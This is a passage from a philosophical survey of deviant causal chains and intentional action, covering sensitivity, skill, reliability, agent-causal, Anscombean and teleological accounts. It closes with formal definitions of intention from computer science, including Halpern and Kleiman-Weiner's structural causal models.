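Mele defended the causal theory in 1997, arguing that the driver couldn't be satisfied with the car's motion unless he had some desire or intention about it, and that in a normal case he wouldn't have coasted if he hadn't wanted to. Di Nucci replies that this shows only that the driver could have an intention to coast, not that he must have one. The driver might intend only to get home, and not bother to intervene because coasting doesn't interfere with that. But this reply counts only against theories that require a separate mental state for everything a person intentionally does. A driver who intends to get home is ready to brake because of that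 intention, so a less demanding causal theory can say that the intention guides the coasting.

Di Nucci also considers treating coasting as an omission, a failure to brake or steer. He borrows Carolina Sartorio's argument that a bystander who decides not to save a drowning child fails to jump in because he didn't form the intention to jump, not because he formed the intention not to. If she is right, perhaps no intention causes the driver's coasting either. But a driver who had fallen asleep would also fail to brake or steer, and he wouldn't be guiding the car. The wakeful driver differs in being ready to act, and this readiness is an actual state that can have causes and effects.

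Other philosophers have used guidance to explain passive, automatic and habitual actions without mental causes, though *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that the versions proposed so far are problematic. A more basic limitation is that guidance in Frankfurt's sense ends when the agent can no longer correct anything. Aguilar mentions ballistic actions, which happen too fast for the agent to adjust once they begin. Agents also can't adjust many outcomes outside the body once they have set them in motion. Di Nucci says the gunman in the stampede didn't kill intentionally because he couldn't control the pigs, but, as Keil noticed, a gunman can't control his bullet in flight either. If ordinary shootings are intentional, they must involve a different kind of control, which the gunman exercises beforehand by aiming well.

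### Sensitivity to what the agent intends

One way to describe this other kind of control is to ask what would have happened if the agent had intended something slightly different. Christopher Peacocke proposed in 1979 that an intention must "differentially explain" the movement, which requires a one-to-one function from the intentions the agent might have had to the movements they would have produced. John Bishop requires only that, over a wide enough range of different intentions, the movement would have differed correspondingly.

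We can write m(c) for the movement that would result from an intention to make movement c. If someone intends c and c happens, then m(c) = c, which is true of the climber as well as of people who act normally. The sensitivity condition also requires m(c′) to be close to c′ for other movements c′ the agent might have intended. For example, a woman who raises her arm to shoulder height would have raised it a little higher if she had intended to.

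To apply the test to the climber, suppose he intends to open his right hand all at once. The intention unnerves him and his hand opens all at once, so his movement matches his intention. Now suppose he had intended to uncurl his fingers one at a time. This would also drop his partner, so the thought would have unnerved him just as much. His nervousness would have weakened his whole grip regardless of the order in which he planned to move his fingers, so his hand would still have opened all at once. He therefore fails the test, whereas a climber who lets go deliberately would have uncurled his fingers one at a time.

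This explains what is wrong more precisely than a related proposal by Markus Schlosser. He argued that the climber's intention didn't cause the movement in virtue of its content, because it worked through nervousness, which has no content. Di Nucci replies that the content clearly mattered, because an intention to have a drink after the climb would have left the climber calm and his hand shut. Di Nucci is right, but the movement still fails the sensitivity test. The intention's content affects whether the climber becomes nervous, but the nervousness then opens his hand in the same way however he intended to open it.

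Peacocke's requirement of a one-to-one function is too strict, however. Scott Sehon describes a baseball pitcher who tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds. The pitcher moves it at that speed intentionally, even though his control isn't fine enough to stop him from also moving it at 70 if he had tried for 69 or 71. A looser requirement can allow for this case by comparing ranges of intentions with ranges of movements.

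### A second agent who carries out the intention

Peacocke's neurophysiologist, who carries out a patient's intentions for her, passes the sensitivity test. If she had intended to raise her arm higher, he would have raised it higher. The more faithfully he carries out her intentions, the more sensitive her movements are to them, so Peacocke needed his separate rule against second agents. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that this rule is arbitrary, because the causal theory otherwise allows chains to pass through actions just as it allows them to pass through wires and nerves. A causal theorist should be able to explain how the neurophysiologist affects the patient's control.

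Bishop answers that the neurophysiologist cuts his patient off from feedback. People usually monitor their movements and adjust them as they go. The assistant who holds a patient's wires together leaves this loop intact, since signals about the position of her arm still reach her brain. The neurophysiologist, however, monitors his patient's arm and makes the corrections himself. Bishop concludes that the patient whose wires are held together controls her arm directly, while the neurophysiologist's patient has at best indirect control over hers.

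Bishop believed that this completed the causal theory, and called it the "Final Breakthrough". On his definition, a person performs a basic intentional action when her intention to do something basic causes the right behaviour through a sensitive mechanism. If the mechanism involves feedback, the signal must return to her central mental processes "if to anyone's". Because this last requirement applies only to mechanisms with feedback, the definition allows for movements that are too quick to correct.

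*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* replies with a case in which the neurophysiologist monitors the arm and also relays what he learns to the patient's brain, so both receive the feedback. If the patient still isn't acting, the destination of the feedback can't be what distinguishes her from the patient with the assistant. Bishop could insist that a second agent isn't a proper channel for feedback, but he already accepts one as a proper channel for the outgoing signals.

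The same paper describes a patient who thinks she is watching her own arm but is really seeing mirrors and fake images. In a similar 1963 experiment by T. I. Nielsen, people saw another person's hand moving exactly as theirs did and believed it was their own. Suppose the patient uses the images to steer her arm and by luck moves it as she intended. The information that reaches her brain isn't about her arm. Bishop could require the signal to originate in the movement. He would then have to say how the signal must be connected to the movement, because a signal can also reach its destination by a deviant route.

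Aguilar raises a further difficulty about what receives the feedback. An intention can't process information and send out corrections. If a control system in the body does so, we can ask which part of that system is responsible, and then ask the same about that part. Bishop avoids this regress by appealing to central mental processes, but he doesn't say what they are. Aguilar worries that these processes amount to an agent exercising control, which a causal theory of action was supposed to explain.

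The patient with the relaying neurophysiologist may still be acting, though. If the neurophysiologist responds instantly, returns every signal and never uses his own judgment, he is much like the assistant. The intuition that the patient doesn't act is stronger if he considers each of her intentions and decides whether to carry it out. Sensitivity doesn't capture this difference, because someone who freely decides to comply every time is as dependable as a wire.

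### Skill and repeatable success

Erasmus Mayr gives an example in which sensitivity again isn't enough, although the causal chain doesn't run through a second agent. One man can wiggle his ears, but only in one way. Another man can't wiggle his ears, but this time his intention to do so makes them move by a deviant route. Neither man's ears would have moved without the intention, and neither man could have moved them differently. Only the first man wiggles his ears intentionally, and an obvious difference is that he could do it again.

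Mele and Moser's 1994 analysis, which Di Nucci reproduces in full, has several requirements of this sort. In slightly simplified form, a person does something intentionally if and only if:

1. she does it, and her doing it is an action;
2. in doing it, she suitably follows a plan that is part of her intention, so that the plan guides her;
3. either it comes about in much the way that her evidence made most likely, or it shows a suitably reliable skill at doing that thing in that way;
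4. her way of doing it is a suitably reliable predictor of success in her circumstances, and this depends appropriately on her having suitably reliable control over whether she succeeds.

Mele and Moser illustrate the role of evidence with Ann, who hands out admission slips at a concert hall, blue for men and red for women. She takes a slip for Harry from the pocket where she keeps the blue ones. The slip is actually white litmus paper, which turns blue when he touches it. Harry ends up with a blue slip, but not in the way Ann's evidence suggested.

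Mele and Moser also require control for intentional action, which excludes cases of what they call statistically reliable luck. Suppose Mike will win $20 if he rolls two fair dice and gets anything but a double six. His chance of winning is 35 in 36, and he rolls a seven. Mele and Moser deny that he avoided the double six intentionally, because he had no control over which sides landed face up.

The woman who guessed the code 4071 clearly fails their test. Anyone who knew only what she knew would have predicted the lock would stay shut. If she had planned to work through all ten thousand codes, the same person could have predicted she would open it. The gunman in the stampede fails because his evidence gave him no reason to expect the pigs, and he wasn't using any skill at driving them. He fails for the same reasons even if the valley is so full of nervous pigs that any shot would be fatal.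 An onlooker who knew about the pigs could then predict the death, but the prediction wouldn't rest on any control the gunman had over it.

The analysis also gives a plausible answer about Ian and the superhero: Ian's shot succeeds because of the superhero's control, not his own. Di Nucci would say that Mele and Moser thereby concede that control is necessary, but a causal theorist can accept this if she can explain control causally. The analysis is weaker in its reliance on the word "suitably", which occurs five times in the original. The word leaves open how reliable an agent has to be, and what reliable control is if it isn't just a high rate of success.

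Joshua Shepherd accepts that it is just that. On his account, an agent has control over carrying out a plan to the extent that she would carry it out repeatedly across a well-chosen set of varied circumstances. He imagines a hopeless batter, Frankie, who shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. To measure Frankie's control, we would make the pitch slightly faster or higher, or his muscles slightly more tired, and see how often he still hit one. The measure also depends on what counts as success. In another example, a darts player hits the bullseye in 11 of 100 circumstances and comes within an inch of it in 46, so his control is 0.11 for hitting the bullseye and 0.46 for coming within an inch of it.

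Shepherd uses the same idea to define deviance. An agent's behaviour is non-deviantly caused when her plan is among its causes, when it fits the plan about as well as her behaviour normally does in such circumstances, and when the causal route involved produces that degree of fit often enough. The climber's movement is deviant because nervousness rarely makes his hand open in the way he planned. The gunman's success in an ordinary valley is also deviant, because a wild shot there would seldom lead to the death he wanted.

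In the valley full of nervous pigs, the wild shot reliably leads to the victim's death. Shepherd discusses a similar case, in which an angel is balanced on the head of a pin and any movement will make it fall. The angel intends to fall, makes some random movement and falls. Shepherd accepts that nothing deviant has happened, because success is easy there. If the gunman's plan were simply to kill by firing, he would seem to be in the same position. To count his case as deviant, Shepherd has to treat hitting the victim with a bullet as part of the plan, so an account that requires reliability still needs plan matching.

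How reliable an agent appears also depends on which circumstances we vary. Suppose the woman at the lock always guesses 4071 when she has no idea of a code. She succeeds at one lock in ten thousand if we vary the code, but every time if we vary only her mood and the weather. Varying the code seems right, because nothing she knows connects her choice of digits to it. So we need to know what her success depends on before we can measure her reliability. Similarly, a patient with a faithful neurophysiologist has a perfect record as long as we don't vary the neurophysiologist's willingness to help.

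Shepherd disagrees with Mele and Moser about the dice. He compares Mike to a basketball player who makes 92 per cent of his free throws. The player can concentrate and breathe deeply, but even after doing everything he can, he sometimes misses. Most actions depend on processes that the agent can't see or alter once they have started, and Shepherd sees no good reason to treat dice differently, though he admits that this is unintuitive. He also cites Joshua Gert's argument that if someone sets off a device that has a 92 per cent chance of killing a person, and the person dies, the killing is obviously intentional, even though the killer couldn't improve the odds.

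### A one-in-a-hundred shot

A poor marksman has one chance in a hundred of hitting a small target. He aims and fires, and the bullet flies straight to the target, as he planned. He is trying to hit it, but philosophers disagree about whether he hits it intentionally.

Theories that require only a matching plan and a properly controlled movement imply that the shooter hit his target intentionally, because his finger moved as he intended and the bullet followed the planned route. Mele and Moser's analysis implies that the hit wasn't intentional, because nobody could reasonably have predicted it. Shepherd's account separates deviance from lack of control. He considers an agent who succeeds 4 per cent of the time, with no relevant difference between the causal routes to success and failure. He says that her successes aren't deviant, although they are partly luck. But he also holds that intentional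 action requires a sufficient degree of control, and one success in a hundred presumably isn't enough.

Di Nucci reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He says that a novice golfer who gets a hole-in-one neither intended it nor did it intentionally, though she tried intentionally. He appeals to two proposed conditions on intending. Paul Grice held that a person intends to do something only if she believes she will do it. Michael Bratman's condition was weaker, requiring only that she not believe she will fail. If the marksman knows how bad he is, he expects to miss, so on either view he didn't intend to hit.

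This isn't convincing. The marksman fired in order to hit the target, and in that sense he intended to hit it, whatever he expected. If he had wrongly believed himself an excellent shot, he would have met both Grice's condition and Bratman's. It would be strange if a false belief about his ability could make the same lucky hit intentional.

The case for denying that the marksman hit the target intentionally rests mainly on the comparison with the lock. If a lucky guess isn't enough for opening a lock intentionally, a lucky shot shouldn't be enough for hitting a target intentionally. But the marksman has some influence over his success. If a shot in a random direction would hit once in a hundred thousand tries, his aiming makes a hit a thousand times more likely. The woman at the lock can do nothing to make 4071 a better guess than any other code.

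The odds alone don't seem to settle the question either. From far enough away, the best marksman in the world might also hit the target only once in a hundred shots. People may be more willing to say that she hit it intentionally, because her hit draws on years of practice and hardly anyone else would have had a chance. If they are right, whether a success is intentional depends partly on how much of it is due to the agent's skill, which a success rate doesn't measure.

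The poor marksman could also plan to keep firing until he hits. If each shot has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting, the probability that he will hit within 500 shots is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. He could then hit the target intentionally, but it would still be luck which shot hit.

There is probably no precise threshold for how much skill is enough, and experiments on what ordinary speakers say about luck and skill may not provide one. The poor marksman's success still differs from the stampede case. The gunman whose shot frightened the pigs can protest that he didn't mean to do it like that, whereas the marksman, had he been aiming at a person, could say only that he hadn't expected to succeed.

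## Views that reject the search for a causal criterion

All these repairs try to replace "in the right way" with something more exact. Davidson thought that nobody could do this, though he still believed that reasons cause actions. Other philosophers take this difficulty as a reason to explain what makes an action intentional by something other than its mental causes.

### Causes without a formula

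Davidson gave his reasons in "Freedom to Act", the essay that contains the climber example. He argued that a complete list of the conditions needed to exclude deviant chains would amount to a causal law, because an intentional action of the specified kind would follow whenever somebody met all of them. Anyone who had that law could stop talking about causes. Davidson thought that people have to mention causes only when they lack accurate and detailed laws. For example, we say that a stone caused a window to break because we can't state the exact speeds and stresses at which such windows always break.

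Davidson also held that there are no strict laws of this kind about the mind. Barry summarises his position, anomalous monism, as the view that every particular mental event is also a physical event, but no strict law connects mental events with physical ones. Keil explains that a person's beliefs and desires form an interlocking pattern, which we interpret partly by standards of what is reasonable. So many things can interfere between such a pattern and a movement that no one could list them all. If someone did find a strict law linking the two, Davidson would say that it was no longer about beliefs and desires.

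This argument works against a formula that predicts when people will act, but less well against a criterion for judging a causal chain after the event. Doctors can define frostbite as damage that freezing does to living tissue, although they have no law for predicting exactly which cold fingers will get it. Similarly, Bishop's sensitivity condition mentions causes and restricts the route from intention to movement, but it doesn't predict when an intention will produce a movement. So the lack of strict laws doesn't by itself show that "in the right way" can't be analyzed.

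Another reason for pessimism is Keil's point that physiologists couldn't pick out the deviant chains unaided. He compares these chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from the main effect only because nobody wanted them. Similarly, the gunman's nerves, muscles and rifle all work normally when the pigs trample his victim. This seems to rule out a purely physical criterion, at least for consequential deviance, but it leaves room for one that mentions the agent's aims and plans.

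George Wilson and Scott Sehon, who both reject the causal theory, treat deviance as a failure to reduce purposes to something that involves no purposes. A causal theorist can accept that failure. Barry points out that someone can believe that purposes cause actions without believing that they reduce to anything else, and that Davidson seems to have held this combination of views.

But Davidson's caution leaves his account of acting with an intention unfinished. In "Intending" he called it "incomplete and unsatisfactory", and it still contained the words "in the right way". He also has no independent way to identify which reason caused the action. According to Keil, he picks the reason that explains the action most plausibly and calls it the cause. This doesn't help with the poisoner who wants both to spare Charles pain and to get him out of the way, since either desire would explain the poisoning.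 Davidson can insist that there is a fact about which desire moved the poisoner, but he can't say what that fact consists in without repeating the word "caused".

### Judging case by case

Keil thinks that philosophers have tried so hard to exclude deviant chains that they have often skipped the question of what the chains deviate from. His answer is that they deviate from the course of events that would have fitted a more specific statement of the agent's intention, which the agent can give afterwards. Before firing, the gunman intends to kill his victim and assumes, without thinking of anything in particular, that things will go normally. Once he has seen the pigs, he can say that he meant to kill the man, but not like that. Keil insists that the gunman is specifying his intention and not revising it, because he would be lying if he now denied having wanted to kill. Deviant chains don't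 deviate from the laws of nature, and Keil argues that they don't deviate from any particular element of the agent's plan either, because plans leave so much blank.

Keil considers this a problem for the causal theory. Only attitudes that exist before an act can cause it, but the judgment that identifies the chain as deviant comes later. He therefore gives up the hope that the reasons that cause an action also determine whether its result was intentional.

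But a gunman might say whatever suits him once he sees the body, so Keil has to explain why the later judgment isn't arbitrary. He sets insincere agents aside and suggests that the gunman's state of mind before the shot already determined what he would have said if someone who could see the future had told him about the pigs. The answer is sensible, but it weakens the case against the causal theory. If the gunman's attitude to the pigs was settled before he fired, a causal theorist can appeal to it too, by requiring that the actual route be one the agent was already disposed to accept. The disposition would be a condition on intentional action and wouldn't need to cause anything.

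Keil's answer also fits the gunman's case better than the climber's. Someone who shot at a man and killed him by causing a stampede might naturally protest, "I didn't mean to do it like that." A climber who lost his grip because his hand was shaking would be more likely to protest that he didn't do anything.

Tännsjö (2009), in *On deviant causal chains*, gives up the idea that one criterion should cover every kind of act. He thinks each type of act has its own standard for what counts as the right causal chain. In the climber's case, what matters is whether he controls his hand movements. Kicking a ball has a different standard, because many of the leg movements in a kick don't respond to anything in the kicker's wish. Curling a ball through the air, as the footballer David Beckham did, has another, and Tännsjö thinks we have a clear enough feel for how it differs from just kicking.

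Tännsjö was responding to Markus Schlosser's proposal that an intention must cause a movement in virtue of its content. Schlosser replies in *Bending it Like Beckham* that nobody required each movement within a kick to correspond to a separate wish. One intention causes one kick, and the motor system controls the movements that make it up. The same is true of someone who deliberately opens his hand, so the examples don't call for different standards. The professional's curling shot doesn't call for a different standard either. She has more control over the curl than most of us would, and less than she has over kicking the ball, but these are differences of degree. If she tries to curl the ball and it flies straight, she has still kicked it intentionally.

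Schlosser also objects that Tännsjö never says what the separate standards are. This is the most serious objection, and it applies to Davidson too. A feel for the right kind of chain is enough to judge the climber's case, because everyone already agrees about it, but not the case of the marksman with one chance in a hundred. Two people who disagree about whether he hit the target intentionally may both know what shooting is like, and without a criterion neither can give the other a reason to change her mind.

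Someone who shares Tännsjö's view could reply that some of these disputes have no solution, and that a criterion that forced one would misdescribe the ordinary concept. That may well be true of the marksman, but it isn't true of every hard case, and we can find out which cases it is true of only by looking for relevant differences. A partial criterion is still worth having, since the sensitivity test helps explain the climber case even though it doesn't settle every case.

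### The agent as a cause

Chisholm, whose example of the nephew began the debate, distinguished causation by events from causation by agents. When a stick moves a stone, one event causes another. But when a man moves his own hand, Chisholm thought, the man himself causes something to happen, and no earlier event causes him to do so. On this view, the nephew didn't kill his uncle intentionally because his agitation, rather than the nephew himself, caused the wheel to turn.

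This gives the right result, but it doesn't explain much. Everyone already agreed that an ordinary driver steers the car himself and that the nephew, once his nerves took over, did not. The question was what this difference consists in. Chisholm could say that it has no further explanation, but then he too has given up looking for a criterion.

Agent causation also doesn't solve the stampede case. The gunman himself caused his finger to pull the trigger, and that movement led to his victim's death. He was the source of the whole chain, but he still didn't kill the man intentionally. Chisholm needs something like a plan-matching requirement to explain why, just as the causal theorist does.

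Others also think that the causal theory leaves out the agent. Barry quotes David Velleman's complaint that in the standard story, reasons cause an intention and the intention causes a movement, but no person does anything. Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. He responds to the friend's offhand comments more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had produced a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had made his remarks so hurtful. His desires caused a decision, which caused the behaviour that carried it out, but he can still believe that he took no part in any of this.

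Barry replies that only an agent can form an intention or acquire a goal, so an explanation that cites such events mentions the agent without treating her as a separate kind of cause. This answers the complaint that the explanation leaves out the agent, but it doesn't identify what went wrong for Velleman, or for a climber who forms an intention and then loses his nerve. Barry recognises this and suggests that Velleman lost the kind of control that intentional action requires. He doesn't say what that control is, so his diagnosis depends on the theories of guidance and skill.

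### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe's followers look at the agent's own understanding of what she is doing. Paul introduces the idea with the example of a man who raises his arm as the signal for an assassination. The same movement could have been a stretch, a vote or an attempt to hail a taxi. It is a signal partly because the man takes himself to be giving one.

Anscombe thought that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe themselves. She called this knowledge practical, and described it as "the cause of what it understands". If we ask someone why he is ringing the bell and he sincerely replies that he didn't know he was, he isn't ringing it intentionally. The same is true if he knows only because he noticed his elbow on the button.

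Paul suggests we can read some later versions of this view as appealing to what Aristotle called a formal cause. An efficient cause sets something going, while a formal cause makes it the kind of thing it is. A potter's hands are the efficient cause of a bowl, and the shape that makes the clay a bowl instead of a plate is its formal cause. On this reading, the agent's knowledge of what she is doing gives a series of movements the form of an action. Paul notes that Anscombe herself never explicitly described her view this way.

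An example that Paul takes from Mele shows how this is supposed to exclude deviance. A philosopher intends to knock over his glass of water to distract his commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over, which distracts her. The causal theory has trouble with this case because it treats what an intention causes and what it represents as separate matters, which can match by coincidence. Anscombe's followers can say that there is no action here at all, because the philosopher doesn't know the jerk of his hand as a step in distracting anyone.

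The account is less convincing when the agent doesn't notice that anything has gone wrong. John never noticed the cramps that brought him down onto one knee. If asked why he was kneeling, he would say that he was proposing, and he wouldn't need to observe himself to say so. A follower of Anscombe has to reply that John believes he is kneeling intentionally but doesn't know it, because cramps rather than his thought are moving him. That seems right, but it relies on the difference between a thought that produces a movement and one that happens to match it, which is what we wanted to understand.

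Davidson's own version of the carbon-copy example raises the opposite problem. A man presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible copies at once, and doesn't know whether he is succeeding. If he is, he is making all ten intentionally. But he knows that he is writing, so the example counts only against the claim that people must know everything they are doing intentionally. Davidson and Anscombe disagreed about causes, but Hunter argues in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* that they held remarkably similar views about the nature of practical knowledge and the need for it.

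### The two gardeners

Paul argues that accounts based on formal causation face their own kind of deviance. She adapts two examples from Anscombe. Two gardeners are pumping water into the tank that supplies a house, moving their arms in exactly the same way. Each has learned from a reliable source that the water contains poison, and knows that the gang of evil politicians in the house will drink it. One gardener is pumping in order to kill them, so that a rival group can take power. The other just wants to earn his pay and doesn't care what happens to them. The first intends the poisoning, while the second merely foresees it.

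If an action gets its form from what the agent knows, without observation, that he is doing, then agents who know the same things about what they are doing should be performing actions of the same form. Each gardener knows that he is working the pump, filling the tank and thereby poisoning the people inside, so the indifferent gardener would intend the poisoning too. Paul calls this deviant formal causation. The indifferent gardener's action fits the form of an intended poisoning, but only because the water he has to use for his job happens to contain poison.

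If we asked the gardeners why they were poisoning the politicians, their different answers would not be enough to show that their intentions differed, because people often disown things they fully intended. Paul therefore asks what makes the indifferent gardener's answer true. Perhaps he reasoned only that filling the tank would earn him his pay, and separately predicted the poisoning. Paul doubts that we can separate planning from prediction so neatly, because the gardener decided to pump this particular water knowing it was poisoned. He could even explain why he was poisoning the politicians by saying that he needed his pay and had no other water.

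A follower of Anscombe could instead accept that people intend whatever they foresee, as Henry Sidgwick did. Anscombe called this view "obviously incorrect". Paul is less dismissive, but thinks we need some distinction between aims and side effects to assign praise and blame.

We also can't draw the distinction by looking at what the agent desires. Paul borrows Jonathan Bennett's example of a bomber who kills civilians to terrify the enemy population. Strictly speaking, he only needs them to appear dead until the war ends, but it would be strange to conclude that their actual deaths were a side effect. An agent can also desire a result without aiming at it. The indifferent gardener, for example, might secretly be a sadist who would enjoy the deaths.

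Paul proposes that an intention is a practical commitment, not a belief about what one is doing. If the politicians switched to bottled water, the murderous gardener would look for another way to poison them, while the indifferent one would make no extra effort. But if the pump broke, the indifferent gardener would look for another way to fill the tank, because he is committed to filling it. Paul thinks these commitments cause and explain what the gardeners are ready to do, which fits easily into a causal theory.

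This is a strong argument against identifying an intention with knowledge or belief, but it doesn't favour causal theories as such. Paul herself says that Velleman and Kieran Setiya face the same problem, because they accept that intentions cause actions but treat intentions as a kind of belief. The indifferent gardener's case also differs from that of the gunman in the stampede, because the poisoning happens exactly as the gardener expects. It shows that someone can know he is doing something without aiming at it, but leaves open whether Anscombe's followers are right about the water glass.

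Commitments don't solve the problem of the water glass either. The philosopher's commitment to knocking the glass over made his hand shake and knock it over, but he still didn't do it intentionally. Paul doesn't claim otherwise, and says that no solution to the original problem is generally accepted.

Another of Paul's objections applies more directly to the non-causal view. Something has to get the philosopher's arm moving when he acts normally, and saying that his thought gives the movement its form doesn't explain what does. If Anscombe's followers add an efficient cause to explain the movement, they have to say why the shaking hand doesn't count as a normal effect of that cause.

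### A cause that represents its effect

Horst (2015), in *Actions and accidents*, keeps the claim that intentions are causes but rejects the standard causal theory. He argues that the theory is systematically ill-equipped to account for the requirement that when someone acts intentionally, it is no accident that she is doing what she intends to do. He proposes that intentions differ from ordinary causes because it is part of their nature to represent what they bring about.

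We can see the appeal of this view in a case where a cause represents its effect only by coincidence. Suppose a rolled-up blueprint falls off a shelf and knocks over some bricks, which land in exactly the arrangement it shows. The blueprint has caused what it represents, but only because of its weight. The philosopher's intention seems to knock over the glass in a similar way. It represents the glass falling, but it causes the fall by upsetting him. If representing the effect is essential to how an intention causes an action, then what happens to the philosopher isn't that sort of causation.

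Intentions also have effects they don't represent, which is a difficulty for Horst's view. An intention to resign tomorrow, for example, may keep someone awake all night. So intentions can cause things in at least two ways, and the ordinary way sometimes happens to produce an effect that matches the intention. Horst has to explain how these cases differ from those where the intention produces the match in the special way. If we can say only that the match isn't accidental in the special case, we have restated the requirement he began with.

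The requirement is still useful, because it covers luck as well as odd causal routes. It is an accident that the woman who enters 4071 is opening the lock, even though every step goes as she planned. It is also an accident that Fred gives the right answer in his test, which he does because his pencil slipped. Horst's requirement therefore seems to exclude successes that plan-matching theories count as intentional. It also raises the question of how accidental a success can be before it stops being intentional. The poor marksman is as hard a case for Horst as for anyone else.

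### Acting for the sake of a goal

Teleological accounts explain an action by what it is for. Most causal theorists agree that actions have such explanations but think the explanations are also causal. Wilson, Sehon and Carl Ginet deny that they are causal. Barry explains that for Ginet, a person does something in order to reach a goal if, while doing it, she intends that this very action will achieve the goal. The intention has to accompany the action but doesn't have to cause it.

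Davidson's argument about "because" is an obvious challenge to this view. Barry illustrates it with Al, who has two reasons to mow his lawn. Al wants it to be tidy, and he wants to annoy a neighbour who won't keep his dog quiet. He decides that spite is an unworthy motive and mows the lawn to keep it tidy. A causal theorist can say that only his wish for a tidy lawn caused him to mow.

Sehon answers by asking what Al would have done if things had been different. People generally behave in ways that suit their goals. If Al is mowing for the sake of tidiness, he would have watered the lawn instead if tidiness had required it. And if he hadn't cared about tidiness, he wouldn't have mowed, even though mowing would still have annoyed the neighbour. Sehon thinks that enough facts of this kind distinguish the reason Al acted on from the one he merely had, without any mention of causes.

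Barry replies that no longer appealing to causes doesn't get rid of deviance. Someone who intends to do something has a goal, and if her intention causes her behaviour, her goal explains it. Barry concludes that whenever an intention causes the intended behaviour in the wrong way, a goal also explains that behaviour in the wrong way, and calls this teleological deviance.

The example of the philosopher with the water glass shows where this argument is weak. His goal of distracting his commentator explains why his hand shook, but only in the way an embarrassing memory explains a blush. He didn't shake in order to distract her, so a non-causalist can deny that the shaking has a teleological explanation. Barry partly concedes this when he discusses Robyn, whose trembling hand frightens the cat off the windowsill. He admits her case may not trouble Wilson or Ginet, because it is far from clear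 that she intends that particular tremor to move the cat.

Barry's argument works better for consequential deviance. Andy's wild throw went in only because a fan happened to blow it there. He threw the ball to make the free throw, and he intended that very throw to go in. It went in because he threw it, but he didn't make the shot intentionally. So a non-causalist needs to say more than that Andy acted for a goal and reached it.

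Barry treats this as a counterexample to Ginet, which is slightly unfair. Ginet's condition correctly identifies what Andy was trying to achieve. Ginet has a separate requirement for succeeding intentionally, which is that the agent not be too lucky, and Andy clearly was too lucky. But "not too lucky" needs explaining as much as "in the right way" does, so Barry is right that non-causalists have a problem of their own to solve.

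Another of Barry's examples is less persuasive. Evan, a powerful hypnotist, makes Marti want to impress him and believe that she can do so only by buying hockey tickets. Barry thinks she obviously doesn't buy them intentionally. He also thinks Sehon can't explain this, because she would have bought baseball tickets if impressing Evan had required it. But Marti knows what she is doing and why, and she would presumably try another ticket office if the first were closed. It seems more natural to say that she buys the tickets intentionally but not freely. Barry leaves open whether acting intentionally and acting freely require the same kind of control. If they don't, Marti isn't a counterexample to Sehon's account.

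Barry also describes a case in which Robyn's cat sits on her keyboard while she is trying to finish her thesis. Robyn is so afraid of the cat that she has less than a 5 per cent chance of bringing herself to do anything about it. To her surprise, she waves her hand, and the cat leaps off. She clearly moves the cat intentionally, although in most similar situations she would have done nothing. Barry concludes that what actually happened can be enough to make an action intentional, whatever would have happened otherwise.

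Robyn was unlikely to try to move the cat, but that doesn't make her success accidental. The long odds concerned whether she would have the courage to wave her hand, and once she did, she presumably had a good chance of moving the cat. The woman at the lock, by contrast, had only a tiny chance of success even when she tried.

Finally, Barry argues that people couldn't control what they do if their goals had no effects. Someone in control must at least be able to adjust her behaviour when events depart from her plan, and it is hard to see how her goals could help her do this without causing anything. He presents this as a challenge to non-causalism and doesn't claim to have refuted it.

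Sehon has an example that might seem to meet the challenge. Godlike Martians want Norm's plans to succeed, so they always cause him to intend and move in ways that suit his goals. Sehon thinks Norm's agency is still intact. Barry finds this puzzling because he thinks the Martians' wish to help, rather than Norm's own goals, causes Norm's behaviour. But Norm's goals do affect what he does. If he had wanted tea instead of coffee, the Martians would have made him reach for the teapot. He is in much the same position as the patient whose neurophysiologist carries out her intentions. Even if Sehon is right that Norm acts, the example doesn't show that goals can explain actions without helping to cause them.

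## Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition: intention as the best choice given one's beliefs

Computer scientists also need definitions of intention, to specify how an artificial agent should settle on a goal and stick to it. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built a logic for this purpose in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), and also offered it as an approximate theory of human action. In their logic, an agent has a persistent goal when she believes that something isn't yet true, has chosen that it will be, and won't give up until she believes that it has come true or never will. As Creel (2005) explains in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, they define intending an outcome as having a persistent goal of having done something that brings it about, after being in a certain state of mind. Just before acting, the agent must have believed that she was about to do something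 that would bring the outcome about, and her goals must not have ruled out bringing it about by what she actually did. This last condition is meant to handle Chisholm's nephew. He had chosen to drive safely to his uncle's house, which ruled out losing control of the car and running someone over, so the accident doesn't fulfil his intention. Creel agrees that the condition works, and accepts that the accident would fulfil a weaker kind of intention defined without it.

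The condition doesn't seem to help with the stampede. The gunman believed that his shot would kill, and he had chosen to kill the man by firing it. The logic restricts what the agent does, and he does the same thing whether the bullet or the pigs kill his victim. Munindar Singh found another way in which the logic makes success too easy. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) explain in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* that Cohen and Levesque's assumptions imply that some persistent goals come true even if the agent does nothing about them. Singh's example was a persistent goal that the German chancellor Helmut Kohl be on top of Mount Everest.

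Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, object that Cohen and Levesque's logic can't represent how much an agent values different outcomes, or what would have happened if she had acted differently. Their own definition uses both. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action made no difference to that outcome. They had AI agents in mind as well as people, because they expect AI agents to need a way to evaluate moral responsibility.

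### Structural causal models

To work out what would have happened, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that say how each depends on the others. The woman guessing the code of a combination lock provides a small example. Let C be the correct code, G the code she enters, and L whether the lock opens, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model needs one equation:

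L = 1 if G = C, and L = 0 otherwise.

C is a background variable, because nothing else in the model determines it. A setting gives a value to every background variable, so this model has ten thousand settings, one for each possible code. G is the agent's choice. Once we know the setting and the choice, we can calculate everything else.

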